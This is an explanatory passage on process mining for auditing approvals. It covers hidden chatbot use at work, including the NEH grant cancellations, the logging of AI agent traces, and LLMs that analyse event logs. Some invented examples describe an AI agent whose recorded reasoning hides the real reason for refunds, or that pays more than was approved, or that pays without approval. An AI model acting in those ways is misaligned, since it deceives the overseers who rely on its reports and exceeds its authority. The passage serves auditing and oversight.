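Detecting recording defects still requires assumptions about what is normal. Goel and colleagues searched for pairs of timestamps that nearly always occur together and found 1,347 such rules, of which 337 indicated missing values. For one pair, about 5% of the records lacked the expected second timestamp. If that timestamp marked an approval, its absence could mean either that the approval wasn't recorded or that someone bypassed it, which is what an auditor would be looking for.

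### Whether a log is fit for a particular question

An early guide, the *Process Mining Manifesto*, rated event logs from one to five stars. One rating for a whole log isn't much help, because the same log can be good enough for one question and useless for another. Martin and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to know the order in which patients receive their medicines, for which times accurate to the hour may be enough. To study nurses' workload, the hospital would need a record of nearly all their activities, but on the Belgian ward only 4 of the 38 observed activities left an explicit trace. The proportion may be quite different on other wards.

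An analyst looking for bypassed approvals most needs to know what share of real approvals are recorded in the log. The analyst can't calculate this share from the log alone, as the unrecorded invoice checks in Vienna showed. One way to estimate it is to observe approvals as they happen and then look for them in the log.

Let *k* be the share of real approvals that the system records and *m* the share of payments without a recorded approval. If recording failures are random, the share of payments that truly had no approval is

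*b* = (*m* + *k* − 1) / *k*

Suppose 10% of a large number of payments have no recorded approval, and observers find 46 of 50 real approvals in the log. Then *k* is 0.92 and *b* is 0.02/0.92, or about 2%, so most of the apparent bypasses would be recording failures. But with only 50 observations, *k* could be from about 81% to 97%, and the true share of bypassed approvals could be from zero to about 7%.

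Observing more approvals would narrow that range. It may be quicker to sample the payments without a recorded approval and ask the people involved what happened, preferably while they still remember.

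## Chatbot use that an organisation's systems do not record

An approval log can contain no errors and still omit the step that decided the case. For example, a reviewer might open a claim, paste it into a chatbot in another browser tab, read the answer and click "Approve". The claims system records only the opening and the approval, in the right order and under the reviewer's name, so the case passes a conformance check.

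The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, writers and research institutions. In April 2025 more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, were cancelled within days. ChatGPT had helped to produce the list of grants to cancel, but the government's first official record of the decision didn't mention it.

### Two versions of the grant terminations

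In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) describes NEH's normal grant process. Expert panels review an application, staff make a recommendation, an advisory council considers it, and the chair decides. NEH hardly ever cancelled a grant afterwards. One official who had worked there for about two decades could remember only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he gave involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

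In early 2025, after presidential orders against spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), NEH staff rated existing grants by their connection to DEI and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for the government's cost-cutting body DOGE, then took over the review. The case didn't involve process mining, but the formal documents and the later evidence give two different paths:

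| Step | What the formal records would suggest | What emails, spreadsheets and testimony showed |
|---|---|---|
| Review | NEH staff rated the grants | Fox also searched for words such as "tribal" and "equality", and put grant descriptions to ChatGPT |
| Recommendation | The agency drew up a list from its own ratings | Fox combined the staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers, and the acting chair didn't know about ChatGPT |
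| Decision | The acting chair, Michael McDonald, ended the grants | McDonald asked to spare some grants, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused |
| Notice | McDonald signed the letters | DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed his signature and sent them from outside NEH's email system |

The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, published the evidence (ACLS, 2026), which includes a spreadsheet with 1,162 grant descriptions. For each, Fox asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI or supply the grant applications. The question was so broad that ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes.

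McDonald told Fox in an email on 1 April that "it's your decision" whether to stop funding a project. He later testified, and the government argued, that he had made the final decisions. In May 2026, McMahon found instead that DOGE had made them and ruled the terminations unlawful.

On her account, this was a hollowed-out approval. A check of who performed each step would have missed it, because McDonald held the office that the law puts in charge of grants. His acceptance rate wouldn't have revealed it either, because a high rate was normal at NEH. Earlier chairs had followed the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the expert reviews.

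It is less certain how much ChatGPT changed the outcome. DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McDonald had asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated rationale made clear it had no DEI component, which suggests a "no" from ChatGPT didn't protect a grant. An analyst could test this by comparing the share of grants DOGE cancelled after a "yes" with the share it cancelled after a "no". If the shares were nearly equal, ChatGPT probably supplied reasons for cancellations DOGE would have made anyway.

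### How the use of ChatGPT came to light

The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. McMahon found that they contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination" and ordered the government to add the missing material. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

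The plaintiffs were fortunate that Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet. Other evidence may be gone; the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the plaintiffs asked for sanctions over deleted Signal and text messages.

A grants log could still have given an early warning. More than 1,400 terminations in three days, at an agency that almost never terminated grants, would have stood out in any chart of monthly totals. An analyst who compared the terminations with NEH's outgoing email would also have found no termination letters in it. Either check would have given an auditor good reason to ask who had prepared the list, though neither would have revealed the use of ChatGPT.

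### How many workers use AI without saying so

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these workers, 58% said they intentionally used AI at work at least every few months.

The survey also asked workers who used AI how often they had "avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work". About 61% had done so, including those who answered "rarely", and about 42% had done so at least sometimes. For access to AI tools, 70% said they used free public ones and 42% used ones from their employer (they could choose both).

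About 44% of the AI users had broken their organisation's AI rules. Inappropriate use was most common, at 67%, among workers whose employer had banned generative AI, compared with 33% where the employer had no policy. A ban is therefore not enough to keep chatbots out of the work, although part of the difference arises because workers without a policy have no policy to break.

In a more recent survey, Gallup (2026) questioned 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Half used AI in their jobs (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, 2026), but only 41% said their organisation had adopted it. Even if everyone in that 41% used AI, another 9% of all employees must have used it without knowing of any adoption by their employer. The real share is probably higher, because some people whose employer has adopted AI don't use it. This use was not necessarily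 forbidden, because an employer without its own AI tools may allow staff to use public ones.

Survey estimates of banned-tool use vary widely. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers had used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers secretly used banned tools. The gap is so large that the surveys probably covered different kinds of workers or used very different questions. The lower figure seems a safer starting point for an ordinary office, but either could be wrong for a particular one.

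The surveys count employees as AI users whether they use a chatbot to polish emails or let it decide claims, so these percentages do not measure the rate of hidden AI use in approvals. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists operational decision support among the reported uses of unapproved AI, alongside drafting, summarising and coding.

### Shorter reviews and similar wording

If the chatbot left no record, an analyst may look for its side effects in the event log. Reviews might take less time, or reviewers' written reasons might become more alike. Both changes have other possible causes, since experienced staff work faster and many offices give reviewers standard phrases. Chatbot use may also lengthen a review if the reviewer carefully checks the chatbot's answer against the file.

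Similar wording is also easy to disguise. In the interview study *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), workers said they hid signs of AI use because they feared colleagues would think less of them. In the prompt, Fox told ChatGPT not to use "this initiative" and "this description", which would have made the answers look less repetitive, but the answer about the plastics industry contained "this description" anyway. A search for stock phrases will therefore mostly find careless users.

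False alarms become a serious problem when chatbot use is rare. Suppose a test flags 70% of the reviews in which somebody used a chatbot and 15% of the others. For 1,000 reviews, it would give these results:

| Reviews with a chatbot | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 135 | 34% |
| 20 | 14 | 147 | 9% |

These error rates are invented. An organisation could measure its own by asking volunteers to review some old claims with a chatbot and some without. Even with good error rates, a flag is only a reason to ask the reviewer about the case, and a manager who treated it as proof would accuse many people wrongly.

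### Recording what happens on the desktop

Task mining reconstructs work from actions on an employee's computer, such as clicks, copying and switching between windows. Some tools also take screenshots. The software groups these actions into tasks and uses details such as a claim number in a window title to connect them with a case. An invented recording of one approval could look like this:

| Time | Window | Action | In the claims log? |
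|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Claim 410 | Open file | Yes |
| 10:02:40 | Claim 410 | Copy description | No |
| 10:02:48 | Chatbot | Paste text | No |
| 10:03:25 | Chatbot | Copy answer | No |
| 10:03:31 | Claim 410 | Paste into "Reasons" | No |
| 10:03:36 | Claim 410 | Approve | Yes |

This recording is strong evidence that the chatbot wrote the reasons, but not that it made the decision, because the reviewer may have decided at 10:02:30. The order of actions can help show which of them decided, since a reviewer who typed a verdict before opening the chatbot probably wanted help only with the wording.

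Task mining misses anything the reviewer does on a phone or a personal laptop. If the reviewer photographs the screen and asks a chatbot on their phone, the recording contains only a pause. Task mining can also assign an action to the wrong case when two claims are open at once.

Employees have reason to object, because the recording can also capture private messages and every break they take. Some who feel watched will probably use chatbots on their phones instead, so recorded use could fall even if actual use does not. Logging only switches between the claims system and a published list of AI websites would reveal much less about employees. Employers also need to check whether the recording is lawful, which is far from certain in Germany and France.

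### Network records and company chatbots

Network logs are less intrusive but contain much less information about a decision. They can show that a computer connected to a chatbot at 10:02, but normally not what the employee asked or which claim it concerned. Canale and Soulis (2026) also note in *Detecting Shadow AI* that network controls don't cover laptops outside the company network or models that run on the laptop itself, and that a relay with a harmless name can hide which AI service a program is using.

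Canale and Soulis built a detector for AI agents that runs on the employee's Windows computer. Every hour it checks connections, settings and installed software, but doesn't read any content. If it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge and doesn't block anything.

They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs. Two simpler rules, which looked only at behaviour, wrongly flagged every program that behaved like an agent but connected to a service without AI. The new detector flagged none of these and found every agent in most runs. It noticed an agent that worked only intermittently in about one scan in three. If scans are independent, eight scans in a working day would find such an agent at least once with a probability of

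1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.96

An hourly scan can find which computers have agents, but it can't connect an agent to a particular approval. The test involved no employees, so it doesn't show whether people would accept the notices or start avoiding the detector.

A chatbot that the employer provides can keep much better records, including each question, each answer, the user and the time. If employees open it from within a claim, the software can also store the claim number, which lets an analyst link the conversation to the approval. The conversation may show whether the reviewer challenged the answer.

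These logs don't include conversations in personal accounts, which matters because free public tools were much more common than employer-provided ones in the Melbourne survey. Employees are more likely to switch to the company's chatbot if it is at least as good as the public one, but they may switch back if they find out their manager reads every question. An employer can reduce that risk by stating in advance who may read the conversations and for what purpose.

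### Asking the people involved

Asking people is cheap and can cover chatbot use on any device. It can also reveal things that no recording contains, such as whether a reviewer had already decided before consulting a chatbot. But people may hide their use, often for reasons unrelated to misconduct. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports from the Deloitte survey that many workers worry their managers will conclude that AI can do their jobs.

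An organisation that wants an overall rate can make an honest answer safer with a coin. Each reviewer tosses one in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly whether they used a chatbot for an approval last month. A "yes" then reveals nothing certain about the person who gave it. If *p* is the true share of users, then

share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × *p*

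If 65% answer "yes", *p* is 30%. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 400 reviewers, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 or 5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The method also can't identify the affected cases.

Organisations can find those cases by asking on the approval form whether anyone used AI, which tool they used and what for. But reviewers will soon learn to tick "no" if "yes" means extra paperwork, just as Polish counsellors learned to leave profiles unchanged. The form should also go to whoever prepared the recommendation. McDonald could have truthfully answered that he hadn't used ChatGPT, without knowing that Fox had.

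## SAP's experiment with logs from AI agents

An organisation that builds its own AI agents can have its software record every call to the model, so it doesn't have to ask staff whether they used AI on a case. An agent trace records the agent's model calls, tool calls and handoffs to other agents during one task. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) turned such traces into an event log and analysed it with ordinary process mining. All seven work at SAP, which sells process mining software.

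Developers can already view agent traces in tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse. These tools display one run at a time, which is enough to find a fault in that run but not to compare hundreds of runs against a procedure.

### Four agents in a coffee shop

The experiment simulated a coffee shop with four agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Order Agent interpreted customers' orders, the Inventory Agent managed the stock, the Barista Agent made the drinks and the Customer Service Agent decided on refunds. Eighteen practitioners, including six consultants, four enterprise architects and a security expert, spent an hour interacting with the agents and produced 371 cases. Some cases contained deliberately induced failures, such as hallucinations and loops, so the log can't show how often agents fail in normal use.

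The log has six types of event:

| Event type | What it records |
|---|---|
| prompt | A message from the user |
| agent_start, agent_finish | The beginning and end of an agent's task |
| call_llm | A request to the language model |
| execute_tool | The use of a tool, such as a program that places orders |
| transfer_to_agent | A handoff from one agent to another |

In one case, a customer asked for an espresso for Max. The first four events all began within one second on 3 November 2025:

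| Case | Start time | Event type | Performer | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2cd03d3f | 09:28:38.479 | prompt | Customer | The request for an espresso |
| 2cd03d3f | 09:28:38.482 | agent_start | Order Agent | |
| 2cd03d3f | 09:28:38.483 | call_llm | Order Agent | 372 tokens in, 27 out, 691 milliseconds |
| 2cd03d3f | 09:28:39.178 | execute_tool | Order Agent | "process_order", 3.7 seconds |

(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.)

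These times mark the start of each step. The model call began at 38.483 seconds and took 691 milliseconds, so it ended 4 milliseconds before the tool started. An analyst who joins this log with one that records only completion times has to convert the times in one log to match the other.

The log's standard activity field contains only the technical type, such as "execute_tool". A process map based on that field would have the same six boxes for a coffee shop, an insurer and a hospital. A second field holds a readable name, such as "[Order Agent] starts", and an analyst should use it for the map.

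Vu and colleagues kept to the XES standard so that existing process mining tools could read the log. Under this standard, each event belongs to a single case, which here is a whole conversation. The method assumes that a conversation concerns only one request. If a customer orders a latte and then asks for a refund for yesterday's tea, the refund will appear in the latte's trace.

### Missing totals and skipped estimates

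The process map showed the Order Agent processing orders 348 times, handing work to the Inventory Agent 191 times and to the Customer Service Agent 66 times. Vu and colleagues then compared the traces with the steps each agent was supposed to follow. In one example, the Order Agent left out the step "calculate_total". In another, the Barista Agent skipped estimating the preparation time and later remade an item, a step that wasn't in the specification.

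An agent may have calculated the total even if the log has no "calculate_total" event. A language model can add two prices while writing its answer, and the log records each model call as a single step. A manager's approval of a claim by phone is missing from the log in the same way. An analyst could check whether the customer received a total and whether it was right.

The log also showed that the agents handled similar orders differently. In 13 cases the Barista Agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink, and in 4 it didn't. That hardly matters for coffee, but suppose an agent skipped a required approval at the same rate. A company that tested the agent five times would have about a 26% chance of seeing five correct runs:

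(13/17)⁵ ≈ 0.26

An agent that passes a test is less likely than a conventional program to pass it again, so a few tests before launch reveal less about how it will behave. This is a good reason to keep checking agents' logs after launch.

The 371 cases used about 4.3 million tokens and cost $9.82, or less than 3 cents each. The average time from prompt to result was 1 minute 49 seconds.

### What the practitioners valued

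After exploring the results on dashboards, the practitioners answered a survey. These are their main answers:

| Answer | Share of the 18 practitioners |
|---|---|
| Process variants were among the most valuable insights | 78% |
| Agent performance was | 50% |
| Compliance was | 44% |
| Transparency improved at least moderately | 83% |
| The insights were helpful or very helpful | 72% |

The first three shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one option. Variants clearly led with 14 people, but performance and compliance differed by only one person. When asked about obstacles to adoption, the practitioners most often mentioned compliance requirements and the difficulty of connecting the method to their existing tools.

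The survey measured whether people found the logs useful, not whether the logs helped them make better decisions. Vu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as well as the artificial setting and the use of a single model. Other models may follow instructions more reliably and deviate less.

Because some of the failures were planted, a follow-up study could directly measure how much the event log helps. Half the participants would get the log and the other half only the customers' conversations, and the researchers would count how many planted failures each group found.

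### What OpenTelemetry records

Vu and colleagues based most of their AI-specific fields on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Developers mainly use it to find faults and delays. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and details called attributes. A span can contain other spans, so the span for an agent's task may contain one for each model call and tool call.

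OpenTelemetry has conventions for naming these details so that different products record them in the same way. The ones for model and tool calls are in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and those for agents are in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*:

| Information | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|
| Type of operation | Required |
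| Company or service providing the model | Required for model calls |
| Requested model, conversation ID, and the agent's name, ID and version | Required if available |
| Model that actually answered, number of tokens, name of the tool | Recommended |
| Instructions, prompts and answers | Optional, off by default |
| What the agent sent to a tool and what came back | Optional, off by default |

With the default settings, a trace can show that an agent used a refund tool at 10:04, but not how much it refunded or why the customer had complained. The conventions leave this content out because it is often sensitive and takes up a lot of storage. For live systems, they recommend storing it separately with its own access controls and putting a reference to it on the span.

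The content of an agent's answers can matter more than the path it took to reach them. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) mined the traces of a small example agent that decided whether to grant access. The process map had only three nodes, and an analyst would have to read the agent's 98 answers to see that they fell into two main groups. In 58 the agent allowed access unless the person was both unauthorised and untrusted, and in 37 it apologised and refused.

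Many systems also save storage by keeping only a sample of traces. Suppose a company keeps one in ten at random and finds three refunds without an approval. There were probably around 30 in total, but the company can't identify the rest. A company that uses sampling should still keep every trace of payments, refusals and other actions that affect people.

The conventions were still unfinished in late 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to their own repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. Holloran (2026) wrote in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* on 4 December that everything in the repository still had the status "Development" and that attribute names could change. A renamed attribute could make one activity disappear from a log and another appear on the same day, which a drift detector would report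 as a change in the process. Storing the conventions' version with each event would make such false alarms easy to explain.

Token counts can also be misleading. According to Holloran, OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text the provider has cached from earlier requests, while Anthropic's main count leaves it out. If a request has 1,000 new tokens and 9,000 cached ones, OpenAI's count is 10,000 and Anthropic's is 1,000. Under the conventions, the count should include cached tokens, so a company has to add them to Anthropic's figures before comparing its agents' token use.

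OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that adding these records takes substantial engineering time for each new software framework for agents. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Careful review matters because a mistake could leave a whole type of action out of the log.

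### From a technical trace to a business log

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats recording an agent's actions, structuring the records and mining them as separate tasks. OpenTelemetry mostly helps with the first. To check approvals, an organisation also has to connect the records to its own cases, activities and reviewers. An invented refund could then look like this:

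| Case | Activity | Time | Performer | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 88 | Check delivery time | 10:03:10 | service-agent | Tool call 1 |
| Refund 88 | Propose refund | 10:03:14 | service-agent | Proposal 5, €40 |
| Refund 88 | Approve | 10:05:40 | A. Moss | Proposal 5, €40, copy of the screen |
| Refund 88 | Pay refund | 10:05:41 | service-agent | Tool call 2, proposal 5, €40 |

The conversation ID is the closest thing in the conventions to a case identifier. But a refund may take several conversations, any of which may also deal with other refunds, so the software has to add the refund number to every span that concerns that refund.

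A shared identifier also helps analysts find breaches that no single step reveals. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) is about workflows that break the rules even though each step follows them. Suppose refunds above €50 need a manager's approval, and an agent pays two €30 refunds for the same complaint in separate conversations. Each refund passes the check, so the breach appears only when an analyst adds up the refunds for that complaint. The paper's proposed system also numbers the events in each workflow sequentially, which preserves their order when timestamps are identical.

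Tool calls are fairly easy to translate into business activities because each tool has a fixed name, but conversations are harder. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to read all the conversations, draw up a common list of activities and label each turn, so that different wordings of the same question become one activity, such as "request_confirmation". This could be risky for approvals. If a customer writes "Sounds fine, but what does it cost?" and the model labels it as a confirmation, the log will contain an approval that nobody gave. It is safer to require a separate action for an approval, such as pressing a button, and log that action.

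The conventions have no standard event for a human approval. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that they also have no way to link an approval to the action it authorised. Companies can add their own operation types, such as "approve", but other companies' tools won't necessarily be able to interpret them.

The log needs to link the approval to the payment because an agent can change its plan after the approval. If Moss approves a €40 refund and the agent pays €400, a log that contains only "Approve" and "Pay refund" passes a conformance check. Storing the proposal number and the amount with both events makes the mismatch detectable.

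The log should also preserve what the reviewer saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) warns that the log of an external approval system may keep the outcome but not the evidence behind it. A GitHub approval, for example, applies to a particular version of the code, but not to a fixed copy of the evidence or to the version of the policy in force. The paper proposes recording the decision inside the agent's workflow and enforcing it when the action takes effect. Its experiments show that this is feasible but don't compare it with an approval system already in use.

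If Moss's screen showed only the agent's summary, which wrongly listed the delivery as an hour late, Moss could not notice the mistake without opening another system. Showing the delivery record as well would give Moss a fair chance of noticing it. Yang and colleagues would also record which tool calculated each figure and which view of the data it used, so that an auditor could trace the wrong delivery time to its source.

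### Whether recorded reasoning explains an action

The SAP log has a field for the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The experiment didn't test whether this text supplies the reasons that ordinary event logs lack. It used GPT-4.1, which doesn't produce separate reasoning text, so the field was probably empty, and the printed example doesn't include it. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that without this text, an analyst can see that an agent deviated but not why.

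One enterprise architect in the study asked for a generated paragraph explaining each result. A model could easily write one, but a paragraph written after the decision would not be a record of how the agent made it.

Reasoning written before the action is better evidence, but it may still leave out something that affected the action or mention something that didn't. The steps in the log have a similar limitation. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs in which an agent gave the same answer to the same question about some code, once after looking up the code and once without looking anything up. The lookup therefore doesn't prove that the answer depended on it, just as an approval in a claims log doesn't prove that the approver influenced the outcome.

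*AgentTrails* (2026) notes that raw traces rarely record which earlier steps each step depended on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds that a log may show a search and a tool call without showing which result changed the agent's plan.

An analyst can investigate further by changing part of the input and running the agent again. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes a method called AgenTracer that replays runs with changes to find the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The same idea can test recorded reasoning. Suppose a customer complains about a late coffee and mentions having many followers online. The agent pays a refund, and its reasoning mentions only the delay. An analyst runs the request 100 times as written and 100 times without the remark about followers, with these invented results:

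| | With the remark | Without the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid | 80 | 30 |
| Refunds where the reasoning mentions followers | 5 | 0 |

The remark led to about 50 extra refunds, but the agent mentioned it in its reasoning for only 5. In the other 45 or so, the agent paid because of the remark but gave another reason. An auditor who read only the reasoning would conclude that the agent was compensating people for delays.

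The analyst needs many runs because an agent can act differently on the same input. The test also requires the original instructions, the prompt, the results from each tool and the same version of the model. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out most of this, and a provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. The repeated runs should use a copy of the refund tool that doesn't pay out money.

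This kind of test is easier to do with an agent than with a person, because nobody can show K. Lind the same claim 100 times and expect a fresh decision each time. An organisation that keeps the right records can therefore learn more about what influences its agents than about what influences its reviewers.

Recorded reasoning is still useful for finding cases to investigate. If an agent writes that a manager hasn't approved a payment but that it will pay anyway, an auditor should look at that case first. An analyst can also compare factual statements in the reasoning with the rest of the trace. If an agent justifies a refund by citing a 40-minute delay but the delivery tool returned 5 minutes, the stated reason was wrong, whatever actually caused the refund.

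### Studies of agents outside the coffee shop

Larger studies have looked for failures in agent traces, though not specifically for missing approvals. *AgentLTL*, which adapts conformance checking to agents' tool calls, cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that identified 14 types of failure in more than 1,600 traces from multi-agent systems.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, studied actions that look proper but break a rule because of facts the agent couldn't see. The Vienna order above €20,000 was similar, since the problem lay in a list of authorised people and not in the trace. Wu and Gong tested five models and reviewed all 600 traces by hand. They had first labelled each test case as a violation or safe, and the review changed the label for 32 traces, or 5.3%. One label per test case isn't quite enough, because a model may or may not break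 the rule in a situation designed to provoke a violation.

These 600 traces came from a benchmark, the access-control traces from a small example agent, and the SAP traces from a workshop. All three sets show that the methods work on agent traces, but they don't show how often agents skip approvals in real companies. The coding sessions on GitHub and the claims at the Nordic insurer come from real work, but the sessions cover only software development, and the insurer's model didn't approve claims.

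## Language models as analysts of event logs

AI agents can also analyse event logs, whether from other agents or from people. A manager who doesn't know SQL or process mining can then ask how often the company paid claims without approval and get a written report. *PMAx* (Antonov, Kourani and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system that works this way.

### How PMAx answers a question

PMAx divides the work between an Engineer agent, which writes code, and an Analyst agent, which interprets the results:

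1. The software reads the log on the user's computer and extracts the column names, the data types and some sample values.
2. The Engineer receives this description, the user's question and a list of functions it may use, for example to filter the log, list its variants or discover a process model. It then writes a program in Python.
3. The software checks the program for forbidden libraries and file access, and runs it on the user's computer.
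4. If the program crashes, the error message goes back to the Engineer, which tries again up to a fixed limit.
5. The Analyst receives the results but not the code, and writes the report. It gets small tables in full and only summary statistics for large ones.
6. The software checks that every table or chart mentioned in the report exists. If one doesn't, the Analyst has to correct the report.

Language models can make up figures when they have to calculate them from a log. In PMAx, ordinary code calculates the figures from the complete log, using established algorithms. The Analyst still writes the text around the figures, however, and the check in step 6 wouldn't detect the error if the Analyst described a fall as a rise.

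The design also aims to keep sensitive data inside the organisation. The log stays on the user's computer, but sample values and small result tables go to the user's chosen AI provider. If a manager asks who paid claims without approval, the result could be a table of six employees' names with a number beside each. The Analyst would receive this table in full because it is small, even though it is more sensitive than most of the log. The organisation could replace the names with codes before uploading the log, or run the model on its own computers.

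Antonov and colleagues tested PMAx on the Dutch loan log with five questions, which covered the usual route of an application, processing times, bottlenecks, and how requests for information and multiple offers affected the outcome. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. The Engineer produced working code for all five questions. The team checked the code by hand and judged the reports accurate but sometimes wordy.

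That demonstration did not measure reliability. It included no comparison with another tool, no outside users and no questions about skipped approvals. The questions came from a report submitted to the 2017 competition, so GPT-5.4 may have seen similar analyses of this log during training.

Step 4 catches code that crashes, but not code that runs and calculates the wrong thing. For example, the Engineer can easily check the log against a model discovered from that same log instead of against the company's written procedure, because the list of functions includes ones to discover a model and calculate fitness but none to load the procedure. A discovered model can permit payments without approval, so the Engineer has to write its own test to find them.

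### Asking the model to read the log

The simpler alternative is to paste the log, or a summary of it, into a chatbot and ask for an answer. Van der Aalst (2025), in *LLMs in BPM*, calls this guesswork and contrasts it with computation by a process mining engine. (He is also chief scientist at Celonis, which sells one.) The approaches can fail in different ways:

| | Model reads the log | Model reads a summary | Model writes code |
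|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI provider receives | Every event | Common routes and their counts | Column names, sample values and results |
| Where the figures come from | The model's own count | The summary, or the model's own arithmetic | A calculation on the whole log |
| How a skipped approval can go missing | The model overlooks it | The summary leaves out rare routes | The code filters it out |

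The Dutch loan log has 1.2 million events, which is probably too many for a single request, so in practice the model would get a summary. It may then fill the gaps with what usually happens in loan applications, which could hide the exceptions an analyst is looking for.

Language models are still useful for reading the text in event logs directly. A model can match different names for the same step or find a comment that mentions approval by phone, and an analyst can check each result.

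### The PM-LLM benchmark

*PM-LLM-Benchmark* (Berti, Kourani and van der Aalst, 2024) presents a set of test questions for language models. In one, the model has to find anomalies in a list of the routes that Italian traffic fines took. In others, it has to write a process model, propose hypotheses, look for unfair treatment or interpret a diagram. *Introducing PM-LLM-Benchmark v2.0* (Berti, 2025) presents harder questions because scores had levelled off near the top.

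A second language model, the judge, marks each answer from 1 to 10. It is given the question and the answer but no correct solution. Berti, Kourani and van der Aalst left out solutions because many of the questions have no single right answer and because published solutions could end up in the training data of later models. However, a judge that can't solve a problem may give a high mark to a wrong answer that sounds convincing.

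Marks also vary with the judge. In 2024, GPT-4o gave Llama 3 70B's answers an average of 7.4, while Llama gave its own answers 8.8. The paper treats this as favouritism, but two models from another company, Mistral, gave Llama's answers 8.6 and 8.7, so GPT-4o may instead have been stricter.

A later extension of the benchmark also assesses the steps in a model's reasoning. *Configuring Large Reasoning Models using Process Mining* (Berti, 2025) reports over 82% agreement when several models classified these steps. This agreement is only limited evidence that the classifications are correct, because the models may make the same mistakes.

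*Configuring and Diagnosing Conversational Agents for Process Mining Tasks* (June 2026) reports the most recent results. The benchmark now had 57 questions in eight categories, and GPT-5.4 was the judge. The study compared a model answering alone with teams in which the same model played several roles, such as "conformance checker" and "fairness reviewer". None of these setups could run code.

The teams didn't reliably do better than a model working alone. With GPT-5.4 mini, the highest average came from a team that focused on checking answers, after the researchers had blocked four weak handoffs between its roles. But that team did better than the model alone on only as many questions as it did worse, and the researchers had chosen which handoffs to block using the same 57 questions. With Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.6, the model working alone did best. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step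 reasoning, so the results probably understate what the models can do.

None of this measures whether a model can find every skipped approval in a large log. To test that, researchers could plant a known number of bypasses in a new log and use an ordinary program to count how many the model reports. Berti, Kourani and van der Aalst suggest generating logs with known anomalies, though they thought the simulation tools of 2024 weren't good enough. Yang and colleagues would also give a model credit for refusing to answer when the log can't support a conclusion. The unrecorded invoice checks in Vienna would make a good test of this.

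### Explanations from less and less data

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, Van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025) tested how much of a log a language model needs to explain a process. They used five simulated factory logs with about 244,000 to 346,000 events each. For each log, they built a process model from the first 10 events, then another from the first 20, and so on up to the whole log.

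Llama 3.3, now an old model, described each process model, named bottlenecks and suggested improvements. A separate copy of a language model then compared the explanation with the process model of the whole log and marked it from 1 to 10:

| Events used | Average mark |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 |
| 100,000 | 7.9 |
| Whole log | 8.0 |

A company that wants a general description could therefore save money by using part of its log. For approvals, the same result is a reason for caution. If staff start skipping a check halfway through the year, an explanation based on the first third of the events would miss this, yet the table suggests that its mark would hardly drop. The marks covered completeness, bottlenecks and improvements, not breaches of rules. Van Oerle and colleagues acknowledge that using only the first events can leave out rare or late behaviour, and they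 use the marks only to compare explanations.

### One line of code that removes every bypass

Suppose an insurer has 9,000 claims in its log:

- 8,400 claims that it approved and then paid
- 540 claims that it approved but hasn't paid yet
- 60 claims that it paid without approval

A manager asks, "Did we pay any claims before approving them?" An agent turns the log into a table with one row per claim and writes this code:

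```
cases = cases.dropna(subset=["approved_at", "paid_at"])
early = cases[cases["approved_at"] > cases["paid_at"]]
print(len(early))
```

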